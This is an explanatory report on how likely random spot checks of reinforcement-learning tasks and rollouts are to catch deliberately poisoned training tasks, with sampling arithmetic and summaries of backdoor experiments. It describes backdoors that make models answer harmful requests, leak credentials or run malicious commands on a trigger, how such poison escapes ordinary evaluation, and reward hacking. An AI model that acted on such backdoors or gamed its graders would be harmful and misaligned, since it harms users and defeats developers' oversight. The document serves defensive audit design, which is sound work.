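# Random spot checks of reinforcement learning environments and rollouts: how likely they are to catch poisoned tasks

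## What is being audited, and what could be hidden in it?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it to teach their models to write code, operate software and do office work, and some need hundreds of thousands of tasks. They build some of these tasks themselves, buy some from suppliers and take the rest from public collections. A random spot check is a review of a random sample of these tasks. One reason for such checks is that somebody may have deliberately corrupted a few tasks so that a model trained on them learns behaviour its developer does not want.

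### One task, from bug report to weight update

*MCP-Universe RL* (2026), which describes a system for training models to use software tools, takes its coding tasks from R2E-Gym, a public collection based on problems that programmers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task consists of a bug report, the project's code with the bug still in it, and tests that the model cannot see. The code comes in a container image, a package from which a computer can repeatedly start the same small, isolated system.

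The training software starts one of these systems and gives the model the bug report as its prompt. The model's only tool is a command line. Over many turns, the model searches the code, edits files and runs tests of its own. When it finishes, a program runs the hidden tests. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail, so no person has to read the fix.

One attempt teaches little, so the software has the model try the same task repeatedly from the same starting point. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes batches of 1,024 attempts, 64 at each of 16 coding tasks. The software then compares the attempts at a task with one another. GRPO, a common algorithm for this step, gives each attempt an "advantage", which Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, write as

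A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation run over all attempts at that task. Say 16 of the 64 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every failing one about −0.58. The software changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the steps in the passing attempts become more probable and the steps in the failing ones less so. If all 64 attempts earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the task teaches nothing.

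This formula depends only on the rewards, not on how an attempt passed the tests, so a model will learn a bad method as readily as a good one if the tests reward both.

### Environments, tasks, graders and rollouts

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for an article published by the research group Epoch AI, and found that the industry has no settled vocabulary. The distinctions are simple, though. An environment is the software setting in which the model acts, such as the container with the faulty project inside it, or a working copy of a travel website. A task is one instruction to the model inside an environment, together with the way of scoring the result. The grader turns an attempt into a reward. It can be a set of tests, a script that compares two numbers, or a second AI model that marks a written report against a list of criteria. A rollout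 is the full record of one attempt. Anthropic calls this a transcript in its guidance on evaluating AI agents, and includes the model's reasoning and tool calls in it.

Anyone drawing a sample has to keep these apart because their numbers differ so much. According to Barber and Denain, a coding environment usually holds a single task, while an imitation of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a Chinese coding model, reports about 800,000 software tasks, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 100,000 environments. Rollouts are far more numerous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection AI, reports over 100 million for one model in four weeks of training, or more than 3.5 million a day.

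### Who builds the tasks

Developers build many of these environments in-house. Barber and Denain's interviewees said developers do this to avoid the supplier's margin, keep their training priorities secret, and use expertise they already have, for instance in AI research. However, an in-house team may not have written everything in the tasks it assembles. Reflection AI, for example, used AI agents to turn changes from existing software repositories into tasks, so people outside the company had written most of the code that its model then read.

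Some suppliers are start-ups that build only environments. One of them, Plato, copies the software and tasks of jobs such as accounting and customer support, and pays professionals to rebuild their own work as simulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn*). Other suppliers are older data firms, such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled examples and have moved into environments. Mercor bought a specialist, Deeptune, in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Software companies also sometimes work with developers on environments around their own products, though the terms are mostly private.

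Suppliers often get their tasks from contractors, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to know whether the contractors have really verified their work or just had a language model do it. Suppliers may also sell the same tasks to several developers, so one corrupted task could reach several models. However, any of those developers might notice it and warn the others.

Open hubs require the least trust in any one company, but they also give the least control over who contributes. Users create the task sets in Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub*, which has more than 2,500 community environments according to the company's *Own Your Intelligence*.

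Developers mix all of this together. Reflection AI's initial pool of coding tasks combined the output of its own pipeline, proprietary tasks from vendors and seven open collections. A pool is the whole set of items from which an auditor samples, and this one contains tasks by many unconnected authors.

### What makes a task poisoned

Training tasks contain plenty of accidental mistakes. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, which describes the repackaging of about 365,000 public tasks, covers two kinds of grading error. A grader may reward an attempt that only exploited a gap in the tests, or it may reject a correct fix because the tests require a particular wording of an error message. A poisoned task is one that somebody built or altered on purpose so that training on it would teach the model something the developer does not want. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology,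 NIST (2025), uses "poisoning" broadly for any adversarial attack during the training stage.

A saboteur chooses what a poisoned task teaches and has every reason to make it look ordinary, whereas honest mistakes are unplanned and the people who make them have no reason to hide them. The right response also differs. A developer who finds a careless test can drop the task and carry on, but one who finds sabotage has to ask what else the same people produced. Auditors of company accounts follow a similar rule. Under *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees such auditors, discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a wider inquiry than discovering an error. But a reviewer may be unable to tell sabotage from a mistake by reading the file, because a test that checks too little can look the same whether it was written carelessly or maliciously.

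Some poison is meant to plant a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or the name of a project. For example, a coding model with a backdoor could write sound code for every customer except one.

Ordinary test scores may not reveal a backdoor. Developers judge a new model largely by running it on standard sets of questions. NIST notes that this usually exposes poisoning that damages a model across the board, because the scores fall. But a backdoor affects only the small set of inputs that contain its trigger, and a tester who does not know the trigger would include it only by luck. If none of the test questions contains it, the model can answer them all as a clean model would and score just as well. When Guo and colleagues planted backdoors through reinforcement learning, ordinary scores hardly moved.

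The training tasks are a more promising place to look. A model has to be trained on the trigger, or something close to it, to learn a response to it, so the task pool should contain at least some trace of the attack. A reader may not recognize that trace, however. NIST cites research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

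It is unclear how often anyone attempts this. NIST's real-world examples of poisoning are a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from material the public sent in. None involved a purchased training task. NIST also considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process, but a task supplier has some of that control.

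### Where the poison can sit

The bug-fixing task has several parts, and any of them could be poisoned. The prompt is the shortest and easiest to read. The reference answer is the solution the task's author supplies as correct. In coding, it is mainly used to check that the task works, but in mathematics or web research the grader compares the model's answer with it directly, so a false reference makes the grader reward a false answer. The grader's code or marking criteria determine what earns a reward. The rest of the task is the environment's files, such as source code, documents, installed packages and the pages of an imitation website. These files are usually by far the largest part, and a reviewer with half an hour will not read much of them.

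Published attacks target different parts of the training setup. *Malice in Agentland*, a conference paper on backdoors in AI agents, treats the environment as a separate attack route from poisoned training examples and base models that already contain a backdoor. Its experiments use agents that learn from recorded demonstrations, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues altered the prompts and left the grader untouched, so an audit that read only graders would have missed their attack. Similarly, the PCAOB warns financial auditors that they cannot discover omitted transactions by sampling the recorded ones, however many they examine.

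### Before training and during it

Before training starts, an auditor can examine tasks and graders. Reflection AI's procedure for command-line tasks is one example. Its software ran each reference solution five times, requiring full reward every time, and then ran a script that did nothing, requiring zero reward every time. An AI judge applied more than 15 further quality checks, and human experts reviewed how well those checks worked. Another AI agent tried to get the reward without doing the task (reward hacking), and the company discarded every task on which the agent succeeded.

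These checks were meant to remove broken and exploitable tasks, though they may catch some sabotage by accident. But a poisoned task can be solvable and have tests that work as described, in which case the reference solution will pass and the empty script will fail, as they should.

Removing a bad task at this stage prevents all of its effects, because the model hasn't trained on it yet. But the reviewer has to imagine what a model would do with the task. Trial attempts help with that, and Reflection AI also ran them before training.

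Once training is under way, auditors can read rollouts, which show what the model did and what the grader rewarded. For coding tasks, Reflection AI had an AI judge inspect every submission that passed the tests, and gave zero reward where the judge found a successful hack. The company also compared rollouts in groups, looking for near-identical fixes with different grades and for suspicious successes. An automatic judge of this kind can act before the weights change, but a person who reads the rollout the next morning is usually too late, and the developer may then have to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. At Reflection AI's pace, a team that read 1,000 rollouts a day would also see less than 0.03% of them.

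### Drawing a poisoned item and recognising it

A spot check catches poisoning only if the sample includes at least one poisoned item and the reviewer recognises that something is wrong with it. The PCAOB distinguishes the same two risks in accounting. "Sampling risk" is the chance that the sample misrepresents the whole, and it shrinks as the sample grows. "Nonsampling risk" includes the chance that an auditor examines a false document and fails to recognise it, which remains even if the auditor examines every document. The PCAOB adds that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible, but that is not a safe assumption for code that an attacker wrote to mislead reviewers.

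Five symbols are enough to describe the problem. In this invented example, one task in a pool of 10,000 is poisoned, and the auditor draws 500 tasks, with every task equally likely to be drawn.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | items in the pool | 10,000 |
| D | poisoned items among them | 1 |
| n | items in the sample | 500 |
| s | recognition rate: the chance that a reviewer who examines a poisoned item sees that something is wrong | 0.6 |
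| P | detection probability: the chance that the audit both draws and recognises at least one poisoned item | 0.03 |

The developer knows N, chooses n, and can try to estimate s. It holds the audit because it does not know D.

With a single poisoned task the calculation is short. The chance that the sample contains it, the selection probability, is n/N, or 5%. The reviewer recognises it in six cases out of ten, so

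P = s × n/N = 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03

and the audit misses the poisoned task 97 times in 100. Perfect reviewers would raise P only to 5%, because 95% of the time the task never reaches them. Reading the entire pool at the old recognition rate would raise P to 60%, at twenty times the work.

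## How likely is a random sample to include a poisoned task?

An auditor needs to find only one poisoned task to detect the attack, so each additional poisoned task in the pool makes the attack easier to catch. The values of P given here are calculated as if reviewers recognise every poisoned task they examine (s = 1). The detection probability P then equals the selection probability, so these values are upper limits.

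### The exact chance of a miss

The easiest way to find the chance that a random sample includes a poisoned task is to calculate the chance that it includes none and subtract that from 1. For example, an auditor might draw 3 tasks from a pool of 10, 2 of which are poisoned. The first task is clean with probability 8/10. If it is clean, 7 of the remaining 9 tasks are clean, and if the second is also clean, 6 of the remaining 8 are. The chance that all three are clean is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%, so the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned task is about 53%.

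Counting whole samples gives the same answer. Write C(N, n) for the number of different samples of n tasks in a pool of N. Of these, C(N−D, n) consist entirely of clean tasks. All samples are equally likely, so

chance of a miss = C(N−D, n) / C(N, n)

In the tiny pool this is 56/120, again 47%.

PNNL, a US national laboratory that makes software for planning searches for contamination in buildings, lists the assumptions behind this kind of calculation: the total number of items is known, the sample is random, and the inspector classifies every sampled item correctly. A developer can meet the first two by choosing tasks with a random number generator instead of reading the newest or shortest ones.

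The exact formula is awkward by hand, but it has two good approximations:

(1 − D/N)^n  and  (1 − n/N)^D

The expression on the left gives the chance of a miss if every draw came from the full pool, with the same share of poisoned tasks each time. The expression on the right takes the chance that a given poisoned task stays out of the sample, 1 − n/N, and multiplies it across all D poisoned tasks. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, show that both slightly overstate the chance of a miss, so an auditor who relies on either will never draw too few tasks, only a few more than necessary.

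The two formulas can give very different results when few tasks are poisoned and the sample is large. If the auditor reads 9,500 of 10,000 tasks and one is poisoned, the right-hand formula gives the true chance of a miss, 5%. The left-hand formula gives 39% because it is for sampling in which the auditor can draw the same task more than once. The right-hand formula is therefore the better choice when the number of poisoned tasks is small.

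### Solving for the sample size

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that plants have not diverted uranium or plutonium, and its inspectors cannot measure every container. They fix b, the chance of a miss that they are willing to accept, and solve for n:

(1 − n/N)^D = b

1 − n/N = b^(1/D)

n = N(1 − b^(1/D))

The IAEA (1982) gives this formula in its *Safeguards Technical Manual* and instructs users to round the result up. In one of its examples, a fuel plant has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. The inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg, the content of 75 containers, so D = 75. With b = 0.05, they have to check 470 containers.

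D in that example is the smallest number of empty containers that would matter, not an estimate of how many are empty. A developer similarly needs to know how many poisoned tasks in its pool an attack would require, and it has to get that number from experiments on poisoning.

Suppose a pool of N = 10,000 tasks contains D = 200 poisoned ones (2%), and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a miss. The 200th root of 0.05 is 0.98513. Subtracting this from 1 leaves 0.01487, and multiplying by 10,000 gives 148.7, so the auditor reads 149 tasks. The exact formula gives a 4.8% chance of a miss with 149 tasks, 4.9% with 148, and just over 5% with 147, so the shortcut adds one unnecessary review.

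The approximate formula never gives a sample much larger than necessary. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the IAEA's sample size exceeds the exact one by at most three items in all cases relevant to nuclear inspections. Aslam et al. proved a similar limit for pools of any size: before rounding, the excess is below 3 items at 95% confidence and below 5 at 99%. Replacing N with N − (D−1)/2 halves that limit and, in the example, gives the exact answer of 148.

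The following table applies the IAEA formula to other amounts of poison in a pool of 10,000 tasks.

| Poisoned tasks | Share of pool | Sample for 90% | Sample for 95% | Sample for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 23 | 30 | 46 |
| 500 | 5% | 46 | 60 | 92 |
| 200 | 2% | 115 | 149 | 228 |
| 100 | 1% | 228 | 296 | 451 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 451 | 582 | 880 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,057 | 2,589 | 3,691 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 |

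Over most of the table, halving the number of poisoned tasks (D) roughly doubles the number of tasks a team has to read, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases it by about half. So the assumption about D, such as whether to look for 200 poisoned tasks or 10, usually matters far more than the choice of confidence level.

### Percentages and counts

If the poisoned share is fixed, the number of tasks to sample barely depends on the size of the pool once the pool is large. Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, calculated sample sizes for the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of its most sensitive items are defective. The laboratory would need to sample 63 items from a store of 100, and 99 from a store of either 15,000 or 10 million. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating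 the Size of a Statistical Audit*, compares this to looking for black grains in well-mixed white sand, where a handful is enough whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach.

Small deliveries require checking a larger share of the items. An auditor with 40 items has to examine 38 of them to meet the same 3% standard, according to Wendelberger's tables.

The sand comparison also fails when the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned tasks rather than a fixed share. If 10 of 10,000 tasks are poisoned, a reviewer has to sample 2,589 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the developer then adds 90,000 clean tasks, the reviewer has to sample 25,887 for the same chance.

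A rule such as "review 1% of everything" therefore has no general justification. Aslam and colleagues make this point about elections, where some US states, including California, required officials to recount a fixed percentage of precincts by hand. A 1% sample gives about 95% confidence of finding a bad item only if there are at least 300 of them, whatever the size of the pool. In their main example, a candidate wins by 1% in a county with 400 precincts. They assume that a cheat would not dare to change more than 20% of the votes in any precinct, so he must corrupt at least 10 precincts to reverse the result. Officials would have to recount 103 precincts to have a 95% chance of catching him. Under a 1% rule, they would recount four and have less than a 10% chance.

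### The rule of three

After an audit that found nothing, the auditor wants to know how much poison could still be there. If a share p of a large pool is poisoned, a sample of n misses it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", a clean sample of n items bounds the bad share at about 3/n with 95% confidence, meaning that if the share were higher, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. Rivest's way to remember the rule is that the sample should be large enough that the auditor would expect to see three bad items at the level of fraud in question. Seeing none would then be a one-in-twenty event. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

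Doctors use the rule to bound the rate of complications that have not happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye for X-ray images that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. The older dye it might replace was known to cause them in 0.15% of patients, so on this evidence alone the new dye's rate could still be twelve times as high.

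Task audits have the same difficulty. If all 149 tasks in a sample are clean, the upper bound on the poisoned share is 2%, and for 500 clean tasks it is 0.6%. In a pool of 10,000, a clean audit of 500 tasks is still compatible with 58 poisoned ones. That result is useful if an attack needs 200 poisoned tasks, but it is little evidence against an attack that needs 20.

### Spot checks on stored files

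Computer scientists have used the same arithmetic to catch dishonest storage providers. A customer who keeps an archive with an outside company wants to know that the files are intact, but downloading them all to check is expensive. The company may want to hide that it has lost data, or it may have deleted files that nobody opens so that it can resell the space.

*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) proposes random checks to test whether a server still has a customer's file. The customer divides the file into blocks, calculates a small tag for each block with a secret key, and uploads the blocks and tags together. Later the customer picks some blocks at random and asks the server to prove that it still has them. The server needs both the blocks and their tags to calculate the proof, so it cannot do this for blocks it no longer has.

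*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer version of the same work, gives an example with 10,000 blocks. If the server has corrupted 1% of them, checking 460 random blocks will detect this with more than 99% probability. The IAEA formula gives a sample size of 451, and the 99% version of the rule of three gives 4.6/0.01 = 460.

This comparison is sometimes encouraging for task audits, but storage has two advantages. First, a computer does the checking, so checking 460 blocks takes very little time and fatigue doesn't cause it to miss a corrupted block. Second, storage can be protected against small attacks. The researchers note that spot checks cannot detect damage to a tiny part of a file, and that changing a single bit can ruin an encrypted file. So before uploading, the customer adds redundant data from which damaged parts can be rebuilt. Minor damage is then harmless,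 and an attacker who wants to do lasting harm has to corrupt many blocks (a large D), which random checks are good at catching. Developers cannot protect training tasks this way, because they cannot rebuild the honest version of a poisoned task from the other tasks in the pool.

### How factories use samples

Manufacturers have drawn samples from deliveries since at least the 1930s, and a developer's purchasing department might well propose their method, called acceptance sampling. A "lot" is a quantity of goods made under uniform conditions, such as one delivery of 1,000 tasks from one supplier. The buyer inspects n items from the lot and accepts it if they include no more than c defects, where c is called the acceptance number. Otherwise, the buyer sends the lot back.

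Any such plan carries a risk for each party. The seller's risk, or producer's risk, is the chance that the buyer rejects a lot of acceptable quality. The buyer's risk, or consumer's risk, is the chance that the buyer accepts a bad one. The two sides first agree on which defect rates count as acceptable and bad, for instance 1% and 5%. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual values as 5% for the seller's risk and 10% for the buyer's. An operating characteristic curve shows the chance of acceptance at every level of defects. A perfect inspection would accept every lot up to the agreed level and none beyond it, so the curve would drop vertically at that level. With a sample, the curve slopes down gradually, and larger samples make it steeper.

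One plan in that chapter samples 134 items from a lot of 1,000 and accepts the lot if no more than three of them are defective. It accepts 97% of lots that are 1% defective and only 8% of lots that are 5% defective, which keeps both parties' risks within the usual limits.

For ordinary goods it makes sense to tolerate a few defects. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling* describes a customer who had found brown discolouration in milk powder but could still use the powder if no more than 20% was affected. The manufacturer did not want lots with 10% discolouration to be rejected. The resulting plan samples 109 items and accepts the lot if no more than 16 are discoloured. Each discoloured item costs the customer a little, and the price can reflect that.

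### Why sabotage calls for zero acceptance

Poisoned tasks do not fit this pattern. An attacker needs only enough poisoned tasks to plant the behaviour, so a lot that is 99% clean may still do all the damage. The table below applies the textbook's sample of 134 from 1,000 to a lot containing a few poisoned tasks, first allowing three poisoned tasks and then allowing none.

| Poisoned tasks in a lot of 1,000 | Accepted if c = 3 | Accepted if c = 0 |
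|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 65% |
| 10 | 97% | 24% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.06% |

Reviewers read the same amount in both columns. With c = 3, an attacker who inserts three tasks is certain to pass the audit, even if the auditor draws all three and recognises each one. That would be absurd, since even one deliberately poisoned task calls for a wider investigation.

Plans with c = 0 are called zero-acceptance plans. The FAO document describes them as the choice for more critical hazards, such as pathogens and foreign matter in food. The IAEA uses one too, because it needs the least inspection. To hold the buyer's risk at 8% for lots that are 5% defective, the textbook plan needs 134 items, while a zero-acceptance plan needs about 50.

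That saving means sellers have more good deliveries rejected. If 1% of a careful supplier's tasks contain some honest mistake, the c = 0 plan with 134 items would reject three out of four of its deliveries. A developer would soon run out of suppliers, or its reviewers would learn to overlook small problems. It seems better to read one sample and apply two limits, allowing some ordinary faults but none that look deliberate. A fault that looks deliberate would lead to an investigation instead of a returned delivery. This works only as far as reviewers can tell deliberate faults from ordinary ones.

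Zero acceptance is also less strict than it sounds, because the zero refers only to the sample. SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* says such plans are intended to create the impression that any batch with defective items is unacceptable, which puts pressure on the producer. The FAO document warns that a lot can pass and still contain bad items under any plan. In the table above, a lot with three poisoned tasks passes about two times in three.

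Some large buyers have decided not to rely mainly on inspection. The US Department of Defense (1996) issued a purchasing standard that encouraged contractors to offer controls on their production process in place of prescribed sampling, to prevent defects instead of detecting them afterwards.

### How sure can a developer be that the pool is clean?

Suppose the auditor reads 149 of 10,000 tasks and finds nothing. If 200 of the tasks were poisoned, the audit would have had a 95% chance of catching at least one. This doesn't mean the pool is 95% likely to be clean, because that probability also depends on how likely an attack was to begin with.

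Veterinary researchers keep the two apart when they try to show that a country's cattle are free from a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, call one the sensitivity of surveillance and the other the probability of freedom from infection. Bayes' theorem connects them. Let q be the probability, before the audit, that the pool contains the 200 poisoned tasks, and assume that otherwise it contains none. Then

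probability that the pool is clean after a clean audit = (1 − q) / (1 − q × P)

With q = 10%, 900 of 1,000 such pools are clean, and the audit passes them all. It catches 95 of the 100 poisoned pools and passes the other 5, so 900 of the 905 pools that pass, or 99.4%, are clean. With q = 80%, the same audit passes 200 clean pools and 40 poisoned ones, so a pool that passes has only an 83% chance of being clean.

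With q = 50% the answer is 95.2%. This is a different quantity from the 95%, and the two are close only because of the 50% starting point. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, which estimates whether Sweden, Finland and Norway are free of a parasitic tapeworm, starts from 50% to represent no prior information, although nobody had ever found the parasite in those countries.

Assuming that the pool holds either 200 poisoned tasks or none also makes the audit look more effective than it is. A developer might instead assign a 5% chance to an attack that poisons 200 tasks and another 5% to one that poisons only 10.

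| What the pool contains | Probability before the audit | Chance that 149 tasks are all clean | Probability after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned tasks | 90% | 100% | 95.2% |
| 10 poisoned tasks | 5% | 86% | 4.6% |
| 200 poisoned tasks | 5% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Finding no poisoned tasks in the sample nearly rules out the large attack but barely lowers the probability of the small one, which a sample this size would probably miss. Nearly all the remaining risk therefore comes from the small attack.

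These results depend heavily on the starting probabilities, and nobody has reliable ones for poisoned training tasks. In the X-ray dye example, Winkler and his co-authors started by assuming that the new dye was probably about as safe as the old one. After the same 167 patients, their upper bound was 0.11% instead of 1.8%. Assuming instead that every possible reaction rate is equally likely gives a bound of 3/(n+1), almost the same as the rule of three. They regard that assumption as unrealistic because it gives a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will react badly.

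A reviewer might start by considering every number of poisoned tasks in a pool of 10,000, from 0 to 10,000, equally likely. If a random sample of 149 tasks then turns out to be clean, the reviewer should be about 95% sure that less than 2% of the pool is poisoned, but should put the chance that the whole pool is clean at only 1.5%. That chance is (n+1)/(N+1), where n is the number of tasks sampled and N is the number in the pool.

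Winkler and colleagues advise analysts to be candid about their prior beliefs instead of concealing them with one cautious-looking number. For a task audit, that means reporting the detection probability for several values of D, separately from any opinion about how likely an attack is. After reading 149 tasks, the auditor in this example could report a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned task if 200 are poisoned, a 14% chance if 10 are, and a 1.5% chance if only one is.

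## How many poisoned tasks does an attack need, and what sampling rate follows?

To choose a sample size, an auditor needs some idea of how many poisoned tasks an attack takes. Researchers have estimated this by poisoning models themselves. Their estimates range from about 15 to many thousands, depending on the model and the hidden behaviour, and most come from training on ordinary text instead of reinforcement learning. In most of the experiments, however, the number of poisoned items mattered far more than their share of the data, so an auditor has to sample more tasks as the pool grows.

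### Number or share?

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to supply more poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, mostly from the public web.

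They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). At random positions in each training set, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. To measure the attack's success, they scored how unpredictable the model's output was with and without the phrase. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

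The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which reduced the 250 documents' share of the training text from 0.0035% to 0.00016% but did not weaken the attack.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which the model learns from example answers. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German when a trigger appeared. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make it do so more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

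The number did rise slightly with the size of the dataset, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its logarithm. According to the formula they fitted to the 8-billion-parameter model, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so relying on this one for much larger datasets would be unwise.

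A later replication supports the general pattern but gives a much higher count. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter tool-using model to secretly send out the user's credentials when triggered. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that threshold, four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions ended with backdoor success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

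When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor often went off without its trigger, which would make it easier to notice. But this hardly limits an attacker who hides a few hundred tasks among many thousands. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so these runs are a weaker test of dilution than the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

### Poisoned tasks in reinforcement learning

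In the most relevant experiments, Guo and colleagues planted backdoors through the prompts of reinforcement learning tasks. The backdoor made a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They added 200 poisoned tasks to three clean sets (8,000 mathematics problems, 10,000 coding problems and 13,000 science questions) and trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on each.

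When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave harmful answers to between 61% and 76% of the test requests, depending on the model and the type of task. For models trained only on the clean tasks, the range was 11% to 26%. These figures are somewhat high because a request counted as a success for the attack if any one of eight answers was harmful.

The attack's success rate stayed about the same when Guo and colleagues added more clean tasks. They also trained the same models on the 200 poisoned tasks alone. In all 15 combinations of model and task type, the success rate was within four percentage points of the rate with thousands of clean tasks included.

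Supervised fine-tuning needed about 50 poisoned examples to match the effect of 200 poisoned reinforcement learning tasks. Guo and colleagues made this comparison on poisoned data alone, so it does not directly show how many of each an attacker would need in a large, mostly clean pool. The reinforcement learning backdoor also worked more often on kinds of harmful requests that were not in the training data. It succeeded 82% of the time in a 3-billion-parameter model, against 39% for fine-tuning with the same number of poisoned examples.

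There is little other evidence on reinforcement learning of this kind. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust against false preference labels (human judgements of which answer is better) because a rule-based grader doesn't use preference labels. That argument doesn't cover poisoned tasks, which Guo and colleagues used to insert their backdoor.

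### The sample has to grow with the pool

Dividing the IAEA's sample-size formula by N gives the share of the pool that the auditor has to read, where b is again the accepted chance of a miss:

n/N = 1 − b^(1/D)

The right-hand side does not contain N. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned tasks, the auditor therefore has to read the same share of every pool, however large. For 95% confidence, the same logarithm as in the rule of three simplifies this, unless D is very small, to

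n/N ≈ 3/D

For 200 poisoned tasks, this is 1.5% of the pool. The table gives sample sizes from the full formula, rounded to the nearest task, again assuming that reviewers recognise every poisoned task they examine.

| Poisoned tasks (D) | Share to read | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 | 5,816 | 58,155 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 149 | 1,487 | 14,867 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 | 1,191 | 11,911 |
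| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 299 | 2,991 |
| 2% of the pool | 1.5% to 0.015% | 149 | 150 | 150 |

The bottom row shows an attack that needs a fixed share of the pool. In a pool of a million tasks, the auditor would have to read 150 tasks to catch it, compared with about 14,900 to catch an attack that needs only 200 poisoned tasks regardless of the pool's size.

A team that reviews 149 tasks from a pool of 10,000 might easily keep that number as the pool grows. Its chance of drawing at least one of 200 poisoned tasks would then fall from 95% to 26% at 100,000 tasks and 3% at a million. Some developers already have pools near the upper end of this range. Qwen3-Coder-Next has about 800,000 software tasks, so a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 200 would take about 11,900 reviews.

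Reviewing a fixed percentage of tasks makes sense in this situation, as long as the percentage is based on D. Reading 1% of a large pool gives an 87% chance of drawing at least one poisoned task if there are 200, but only a 39% chance if there are 50.

These calculations assume that the auditor draws tasks one at a time from the whole pool. They change if the poisoned tasks are concentrated in one group, such as a single supplier's delivery, and the auditor samples by delivery.

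### Could a real attack need fewer tasks?

A lower D makes the audit harder, so the most worrying uncertainties are those that could lower it. One is model size. Guo and colleagues poisoned models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are probably much bigger.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that larger models were easier to poison. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model further on clean data, including with reinforcement learning, to make it a command-line agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a malicious command when it saw a trigger. With the more effective of two triggers, the smallest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts, the middle one on 52% and the largest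 on 93%.

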